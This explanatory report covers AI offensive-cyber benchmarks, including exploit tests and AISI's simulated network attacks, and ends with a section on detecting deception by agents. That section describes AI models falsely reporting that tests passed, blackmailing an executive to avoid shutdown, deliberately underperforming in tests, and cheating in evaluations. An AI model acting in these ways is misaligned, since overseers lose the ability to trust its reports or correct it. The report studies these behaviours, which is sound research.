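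The best-documented example is a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take complete control of machines running a certain file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit within several hours, without human help after the first request. Opus 4.6 had also exploited the flaw, but only with a person guiding it. The flaw was easier to exploit because the standard defences against this type of error happened not to cover the faulty code.

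Linux was harder to exploit, and although the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a remote takeover. It did better at attacks that start from an ordinary user's account. It wrote nearly a dozen exploits that combined two, three or four flaws to give such a user full control of the machine. In another test, the researchers gave it 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts on those produced a working exploit. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

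Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of its unreleased reports so that it can later prove the reports existed at the time, though Carlini and colleagues admit that the fingerprints don't prove anything about what the reports contain.

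Much of the criticism concerned a test on Firefox 147. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes and ran five attempts from each. In 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%), the model wrote an exploit that achieved full code execution, meaning that the exploit could run any instructions. Opus 4.6 had managed two. But Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, had found the crashes. The test also ran Firefox's script engine without the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so an attacker would have needed further exploits to take over a real user's computer. Anthropic also acknowledged in its own documentation that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Without those two, the success rate fell below 5%.

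The 72.4% mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview recognised and used one of two promising flaws, because in each attempt it could look through the crashes and choose the most useful one. It is not the share of Firefox flaws the model could exploit, for which the rate below 5% is a better guide. The skill still matters, since an attacker needs only one promising flaw. On the same test, Anthropic's September figures were 52.4% for Opus 5, 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not repeat the version without the two flaws, so the rise doesn't show whether the newer models can exploit less promising ones.

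Another objection came from an independent test in which all eight openly available models identified one of Anthropic's headline flaws. One of them was small enough to cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). How much this undermines the original claim depends on how much code the models had to search, since recognising a flaw in the right few lines is far easier than finding those lines in a whole operating system. Carlini and colleagues had already written that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. They thought the advance was in exploiting flaws, and small models have yet to show a similar ability to do that. In ExploitGym, the open model GLM-5.1, which is not especially small, exploited 4 flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 157.

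The research organisation Epoch AI examined the charge of hype and found that part of the disagreement arose because some sceptics were discussing an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Models also already scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5, so those tests could not show much difference. On Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability, which includes newer tests, Mythos Preview is well ahead in exploitation. The critics were right about the Firefox percentage, but the claim of a large jump has held up.

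### Current results on exploit benchmarks

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, tests the last stages directly. An agent receives a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then run code it isn't authorised to run and retrieve a secret value. The flaws come from ordinary programs, V8, and the Linux kernel. In their main test, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences and stopped each attempt after two hours. The May rows in the table show their results, and the September rows come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

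| Model | Reported | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | May 2026 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 22.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 30.4% |
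| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 42.4% |

The two sets of rows are not strictly comparable. In September, Anthropic counted 869 flaws in the benchmark instead of 898, and OpenAI ran its own two models without a time limit. More time helps some models. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept adding successes well past the two-hour mark, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 17.5% to 42.4% in four months.

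The leading models also ran without their developers' usual safeguards, so the table indicates what the models can do. People with ordinary access would get much less. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits.

Standard defences still stop most of these exploits. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded with 45 of its 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 with 21 of its 120, and Opus 4.6 with none of its 15. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that create a hard barrier to remain useful, but they think those that mainly make an attacker's work tedious may weaken, because a model can easily repeat tedious steps.

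ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests models on 41 V8 flaws with V8's defences on. It awards credit for 16 abilities, ranging from reaching a flaw to gaining full control. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model in the standard set-up did so with any. Anthropic ran its own models in this comparison, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts. By September, Mythos 5.1 was gaining full control in 222 of 410 runs, and OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

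Every flaw in ExploitBench was public before these tests, so some may have appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. It scored 39.0%, far below its 100% on the older flaws. Memory of published exploits may explain part of that gap, but OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow full control under the test's rules, so the highest possible score is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the new flaws, or 11.5% with looser limits, which suggests that recall alone doesn't explain Astra's lead. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

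Cheng and colleagues dealt with the memory problem differently, by using 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that were all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, given eight tries at each. It stole $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next best model. The sample is small, and a few contracts holding large sums can dominate the total.

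The newest results are more about finding flaws than exploiting them. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rates the two models roughly equal on its other evaluations, according to a footnote reported in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

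All these tests start with a program that the agent can examine and attack at leisure. A real intrusion also involves moving through a network of machines, which requires planning as well as exploits.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders can use the same abilities. An exploit helps a software maker decide which flaws to repair first, and Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unexploitable if the model had not exploited it. Two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive models had left fewer and subtler bugs, which suggests that a well-maintained program can eventually have few flaws left. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of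 Mythos 5.1, so the earlier rounds had missed many bugs.

Few projects can repair flaws at Mozilla's pace. Anthropic said in May that its first 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. In April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic's researchers had found in their products. According to Jai Vijayan in the magazine Dark Reading, the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated in September that only 10% of the flaws discovered had been disclosed and fewer than 1% had a fix. Garrity must have counted a larger or different set than the partners' 10,000, since Mozilla's 271 patches alone would be 2.7% of that number. Even a fix rate several times higher than his would leave most of the flaws open.

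People do most of the work after a model finds a flaw. Anthropic pays security professionals to check the most serious findings before it reports them. The software's maintainers then have to confirm the flaw, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing else. Anthropic intends to publish the details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it, but a flaw that it hasn't yet reported has no publication deadline.

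Not every flaw in the queue is urgent, and a crash test that proves a memory error exists doesn't show how much the error matters. Carlini and colleagues found that their hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Garrity found less agreement between the model and maintainers, with the model rating about 90% of its finds as high severity and the maintainers closer to 60%. Maintainers know better how people use their software, so the raw count probably makes the backlog look somewhat more alarming than it is.

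In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that sign up, and sends them reports that no person has checked first. This removes one bottleneck but leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic argues that its models' reports have improved greatly since the beginning of the year.

Models can also write patches. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 920 real flaws in which an agent has to find the flaw, prove that it exists and patch it. A patch is harder to verify than an exploit, because an exploit only has to work once, while a patch must block every way of triggering the flaw and leave the program working. Human programmers also make mistakes with patches, and the tests for *CyberGym* revealed 18 old ones that had not completely fixed their flaws.

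Even a good patch creates a new danger for anyone who is slow to install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the time before everyone has installed an update the "patch gap" and attribute a large part of real-world harm to it. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. Mythos Preview did this for Linux, given only the flaw's public identifier and the patch. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise software makers to release patches sooner and users to install them automatically.

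They also expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software random input. Attackers used fuzzers too, but software makers now run them routinely and fix much of what they find. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer can only trigger the crash, and a person still has to write the exploit.

Defenders have a head start for now. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations must apply for access to Mythos, and the version for everyone else has strong cybersecurity safeguards. But Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. A browser maker that updates its users' machines automatically can find and fix many flaws in that time. The owner of a factory controller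 or an old hospital system may be waiting for a patch from a company that no longer supports the product, in which case a faster way to find flaws mainly increases the owner's risk.

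## What does planning over many steps add to the risk?

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine, which rarely holds what the attacker wants. To steal a company's research, an intruder has to map the network, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and gain wider privileges. Earlier models could do many of these steps individually but seldom completed a long series of them. In December 2026, British government testers reported that two OpenAI models had completed such a series on a simulated company network in every run not cut short by technical problems.

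### Why long tasks used to defeat models

Suppose a task has *n* steps, every one of them has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, the whole task succeeds with probability

pⁿ.

In an attack of 32 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attempts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 72%. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second would complete nearly four times as many attacks.

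Under the same formula, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is about 14 steps when p is 95% and 69 when p is 99%. Halving the error rate per step doubles this length, so steady progress on short tasks can look like a sudden jump on long ones.

So far the model has had only one try at each step, but an agent can try again. If it has *k* independent tries, it fails the step only when all of them fail, so the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A step that works 80% of the time fails three times in a row in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. Over 32 steps, allowing three tries at each step instead of one raises the chance of completing the task from under 0.1% to about 77%.

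| Success rate of a single try | 32 steps, one try each | Two tries each | Three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A model that is right 80% of the time and gets three tries succeeds slightly more often than one that is right 99% of the time and gets only one. Agents could therefore improve a great deal at long tasks just by getting better at noticing and repairing their failures.

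The 77% figure is correct only if the tries are independent, and often they aren't. A model with an average success rate of 80% might have an 80% chance at every step, or it might always succeed at four kinds of step out of five and always fail at the fifth, perhaps because it gets a certain network protocol wrong. In the second case, three tries are no better than one, and the chance of getting through 32 steps stays below 0.1%.

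An agent also has to notice when a step has failed. If it wrongly concludes that a password works, it may spend hours on a plan that depends on that password. The Replit agent that wiped a live database seems to have made this kind of mistake.

On a live network, failed tries can also alert defenders. If each failed try carries a 10% chance that defenders notice and shut the agent out, an equally skilled agent's chance of completing the 32 steps falls from 77% to about 38%.

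The steps of an attack are not always independent, and sometimes this helps the attacker. What an agent learns at one step, such as how a company names its servers, can make later steps easier. A real network also usually has more than one way through. If five independent routes each offer a one-in-five chance of success, an agent that can try them all gets through about 67% of the time. To benefit, the agent has to recognise that a route won't work, go back and pick another before it runs out of time or money. Much of what people call planning in these systems consists of such decisions.

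### How METR measures the length of tasks

Counting steps works for a test whose designers laid out the steps, but most work doesn't divide into clear steps. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR uses a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. METR times skilled people on many of the tasks and estimates the time for the others. It then runs a model on the tasks repeatedly and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

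A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. Its horizon at 80% success is considerably shorter. METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, whereas an attacker in an unfamiliar network often can't tell whether an approach is working.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

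METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that the model often fails, and few of its tasks are long enough. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest ones, and a few results can move that point a long way. The figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore more usable than the one for Mythos Preview, though it is also close to the limit of what METR can measure.

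The trend is somewhat easier to estimate than the latest value. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI also estimates a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The revision raises the implied growth from a little under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. In May, AISI said that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

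The February estimate allowed each model 2.5 million tokens. When AISI raised the limits on computing, models solved harder tasks, and the apparent speed of progress changed too. So a time horizon depends partly on how much computing the evaluator allows. The limit affects long tasks most, because an agent that retries and backtracks uses many more tokens than one that goes straight to the answer.

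### A 32-step attack with a planted route

Time horizons are measured on many separate tasks. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Experts build each range for AISI from machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged in a chain where one weakness leads to the next. The agent starts with access to the network and has to work through the chain without human help.

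The test range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes nine milestones, from an initial look round the network to full control of it. Progress depends on how much text a model can generate and read in one attempt. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, stopped advancing early, while Mythos Preview and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 advanced rapidly after the first million tokens. More tries seem to have helped GPT-4o little, as one would expect if it lacked an ability the attack required.

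Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

If failures were spread evenly over the 32 steps, completing 3 attacks in 10 would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and completing 6 in 10 would require 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. But with only ten attempts per version, luck could also explain the difference.

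An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and each attempt costs little. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run of 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for each attempt, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models anyone can download.

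GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and the open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on this range. A cheap run is of little use to an attacker while it has almost no chance of finishing, but these prices suggest that cost won't hold attackers back for long once open models can complete such a chain.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI cautions against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. In any test with a long chain of steps, an early obstacle can hide what a model could do later. The newer version completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts.

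Neither range had active defenders, defensive software or a penalty for setting off alarms. A failed attempt only used up some tokens, and retries help most under those conditions. The success rates therefore indicate whether a model can keep an attack going, but are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a network that somebody is watching. AISI was also nearing the limit of the progress its tests could measure. By July, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing "The Last Ones".

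### "Zero Energy", a network with no planted route

AISI spent five months building and securing a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company with valuable commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

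The network has three separately managed parts, for the company's general business, its system administration and its research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation so their passwords don't end up on ordinary machines. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes it harder to forge or read. Software on the machines looks for malicious programs.

The agent started on a machine connected to this network, but had no account or password for the network. Its goal was to get the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that lets a computer check the password without storing it. On Windows networks, an attacker can often log in with the hash itself, so anyone who has this account's hash can control the Windows machines in the research part.

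The designers planted a series of weaknesses that led to the goal on "The Last Ones", but they planted no route on "Zero Energy", so an agent that found something odd had to work out whether it was a weakness, whether it led anywhere and whether another approach would be a better use of its time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

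On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem interrupted its twelfth.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
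| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million token limit behind AISI's February estimate of the cyber time horizon. A test with that limit could have missed this ability altogether.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Over a route as long as "The Last Ones", even that rate would require the agent to get through each step about 99.2% of the time, including retries. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each try would reach 99.2% with three independent tries per step, so the result doesn't require a model that hardly ever makes mistakes.

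AISI's description of the runs also suggests that the models could recover from setbacks. According to the technical report quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned on different machines. They built their own tools or repaired existing ones that didn't work. They used cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols.

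AISI had not seen such behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. Part of the work was deciding what to examine, which most exploit benchmarks do not require.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful comparison because it had come close to finishing "The Last Ones". Following a planted chain was evidently easier than finding a route. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI said that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup. Sol's failures show that the Astra models are better under the conditions of this test, but they don't show that Sol lacks the ability entirely.

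A separate evaluation found a similar pattern. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous cyber abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with Sol on single tasks and longer scenarios. The differences were smaller on the single tasks, where both models were already strong. Astra succeeded in 100% of the single tasks on network attacks, against Sol's 94%, and in 100% of those on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. Modest gaps on short tasks can still decide whether a long attack succeeds, because the chance of failure adds up over many steps. Over ten independent steps, a success rate of 94% per step gives a 54% chance of finishing, while 85% gives only a 20% chance.

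### What "Zero Energy" left out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results apply to someone who has got round the safeguards, stolen a model or obtained special access, rather than to the general public. They would also apply to a user of an equally capable open model, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

The most important omission for a long attack is a security team. Protective software ran automatically on the machines, but no human or AI investigated alerts or cut the intruder off. In the earlier calculation, even a modest chance of discovery after each failed try can halve the success rate of a 32-step attack. An agent that experiments with unfamiliar services probably fails many times.

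Irregular's evaluation suggests that models are still weak at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks, barely more than Sol's 51%, even though it had improved considerably at attacking. Peter Haigh of the NCSC likewise said that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

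AISI had also turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated machines. One of them was Credential Guard, which keeps password hashes in a part of memory that hijacked software can't easily read. Since the goal was a password hash, turning it off may have made the attack easier. How much easier depends on where the attacker gets the hash, because Credential Guard doesn't protect the central account database on the servers that manage a Windows network.

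The machines had no security updates released since the start of September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, so the newest updates on the machines were at least ten weeks old. A company that installs updates promptly would have fixed some of the known flaws by then. But many companies take longer than ten weeks, and for them the test was realistic in this respect.

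A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and use them to reach protected internal services, including the servers that check passwords, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords or internet access. Diario TI reports that AISI's review before the test missed the fault.

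This matters most for judging whether a model could break into a company from outside, which "Zero Energy" didn't test properly. It matters less for planning, since "The Last Ones" also begins after the attacker has gained access. But it is uncertain how many of the 23 successful runs would have succeeded without the fault. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test starting positions both outside and inside, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

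The simulated company, "Zero Energy", was small and ran everything on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely at least partly on cloud services, often including the service that checks who is logging in. Zero Energy also had no real employees and no old systems built up over the years.

Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, and others made it harder. A large company has more machines to search and may have better monitoring, but it also has forgotten accounts, outdated servers and staff who click on fraudulent links. Haigh pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test also had a narrow goal, which was to obtain one administrator's hash. That is a serious breach, but a real thief would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out of the network unnoticed.

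Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, but the model succeeded 11 times on "Zero Energy", a network that AISI calls hardened. Irregular and AISI probably use the word differently. "Zero Energy" was well defended by ordinary standards, but less well than its designers had intended, because Credential Guard was off, the updates were older and a router was faulty.

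Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its goal. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a correct final answer isn't enough to show that a model carried out the attack. The descriptions of what the Astra models tried and what tools they built are important evidence alongside the count of successful runs.

Other limits make the results understate what the models can do. AISI told the models only the objective, and it expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do on this range, but not for their chances against a real company, where a security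 team could stop an attack that would have succeeded on the range.

At the median cost, a hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,000, so money would hardly limit an attacker. On a monitored network, the attacker is more likely to be limited by how soon someone reacts to an alert. There are 62 hours between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, enough for the median run of either Astra model. If a company's security staff work only on weekdays, its software might detect the intruder on Friday night, and the company might still lose control of its network before anyone reads the warning.

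## When is a model deceiving rather than mistaken?

An agent that works alone for hours also reports on its own work, and its user may have little other evidence of what it did. Suppose a programming agent changes some code, runs tests to check that the program still works, and tells its user that "the tests passed" when they failed. The user has a false belief whatever the cause, but the cause affects what else the user should distrust.

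When an agent falsely reports that a test passed, it may be mistaken or deceptive. If the test program crashed before it printed a result, the agent may have filled the gap with the most likely outcome, which is an ordinary hallucination. It may also have repeated a false source, such as an old log file that shows a pass from before the change. Both of these are mistakes, but the agent is deceiving the user if its own record shows the failure a few lines above the report and it wrote the opposite to get the work accepted.

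### Telling a lie from an error

The harness usually records every command and result, so an investigator can see whether a line such as "3 tests failed" was in the text the agent worked from. If it was, missing information does not explain a false report, but the agent may still have overlooked the line, since models misread long logs. On long tasks, the harness also replaces older text with a summary (called compaction), which can lose or distort a result.

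The investigator can then show the same log to a fresh copy of the model that has no task to finish and ask whether the tests passed. If the copy answers correctly almost every time, the model can read the log, so something about the original situation changed its answer.

Honest errors tend to fall in both directions. If an agent reports on 200 jobs, half with passing tests and half with failing ones, and misreads 5% of the logs, it will report about five failures as passes and about five passes as failures. If it instead reports 20 failures as passes and no passes as failures, its errors favour the answer that finishes the job. This could still be a habit of guessing "passed", because that may be the more common result in the text the model learned from. A better test is to keep the logs the same and change what depends on the result. If false reports of a pass become much more common when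 a pass ends the task, the agent is responding to the incentive.

Attempts to hide the truth, such as deleting a log or inventing a second opinion, are stronger evidence of deception, because an agent that is merely mistaken has no reason to make them.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. If an agent writes there that the tests failed but it will report that they passed, that is good evidence of deception. But Anthropic, which relied heavily on such reasoning to investigate its own models, warns that models do not always write down everything that influences them. Reasoning that shows no sign of deception is therefore only weak evidence of honesty.

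When investigators say that a model "knew" the tests had failed, they can mean that the correct information was available to the model and that the model uses it correctly when nothing depends on the answer. This does not require the model to have a mind like a person's.

### MASK: honesty apart from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on the comparison with a neutral question. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The test has three steps.

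1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful. It might ask for a press statement on behalf of somebody who would prefer a different figure.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims. The example counts as a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief.

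If a model consistently gives the poverty rate as 15%, even under pressure, it is inaccurate but honest. If it evades the question or has no consistent belief, the example does not count as a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and in the results they highlight, no model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. The rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are little guide to current ones. The relationship between computing power and honesty may last longer. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to developers' design choices, so the correlation doesn't prove that more computing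 power itself makes models lie. But given these results, developers can't assume that a model that hallucinates less will also lie less.

The labels are fairly reliable. When people checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been honest. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive.

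The lies that MASK records are hard to interpret, because the benchmark builds the intention to mislead into its prompts and does not check for it in each answer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of MASK prompt. One gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story, and another tests whether it will produce disinformation on request. A model that complies may only be playing a role or following instructions. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2 points, so the lying depends partly on how a model interprets its instructions.

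A person who believes a model's false statement is no better off if someone told the model to make it. But who wanted the lie matters a good deal to the agent's operator. A model that lies at its operator's request is a tool for misuse. If it misleads the operator, its reports are unreliable when the operator needs them. Most of the concern about deceptive agents is about models that mislead the people they work for, or outsiders, without being asked to.

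### Staged offices, and models that notice the staging

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models a goal and an obstacle instead of asking them for false statements. It put 16 models from several developers in control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80%, although nobody had suggested blackmail.

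Because the blackmail threat rested on true information, the study is better evidence that models will harm someone to reach a goal than that they will deceive. Critics also pointed out that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had closed off most other ways of avoiding the shutdown and placed the compromising secret where the model would find it, so a model trained on many stories might just have continued the plot.

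In the study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the model had only been acting out a story, as that objection holds, recognising the fiction should not have made it stop. But the same figures suggest that a model that recognises tests will look safer in them than it is elsewhere.

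In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one example, OpenAI's o3 read in a document that developers would not release a model that did too well at chemistry, and deliberately got some chemistry questions wrong. In an ordinary accuracy test, these answers would have looked like ignorance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this sandbagging, which it defines as underperforming on purpose in a test, often to avoid extra oversight.

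OpenAI and Apollo then trained the models to consult written principles against covert action before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model, o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement therefore came from models behaving better because they recognised a test, but nobody knows how much.

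Liu and colleagues report that when bad examples made up just 1–5% of the data used for further training, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. A model that lies in one test may therefore have picked up a general habit of dishonesty rather than be following a plan.

Developers now describe similar behaviour in their system cards. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing in a simulated business, even though it had earlier called this unethical. However, Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5 could behave.

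The broadest criticism of this research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at AISI. The paper compares the research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers often read meaning into a few striking exchanges, and later analysis of films showed that trainers had unintentionally prompted many of the signs. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming", which they said relied on anecdotes, often lacked a control condition or a clear hypothesis, and described behaviour in words such as "pretend" that imply human-like intention.

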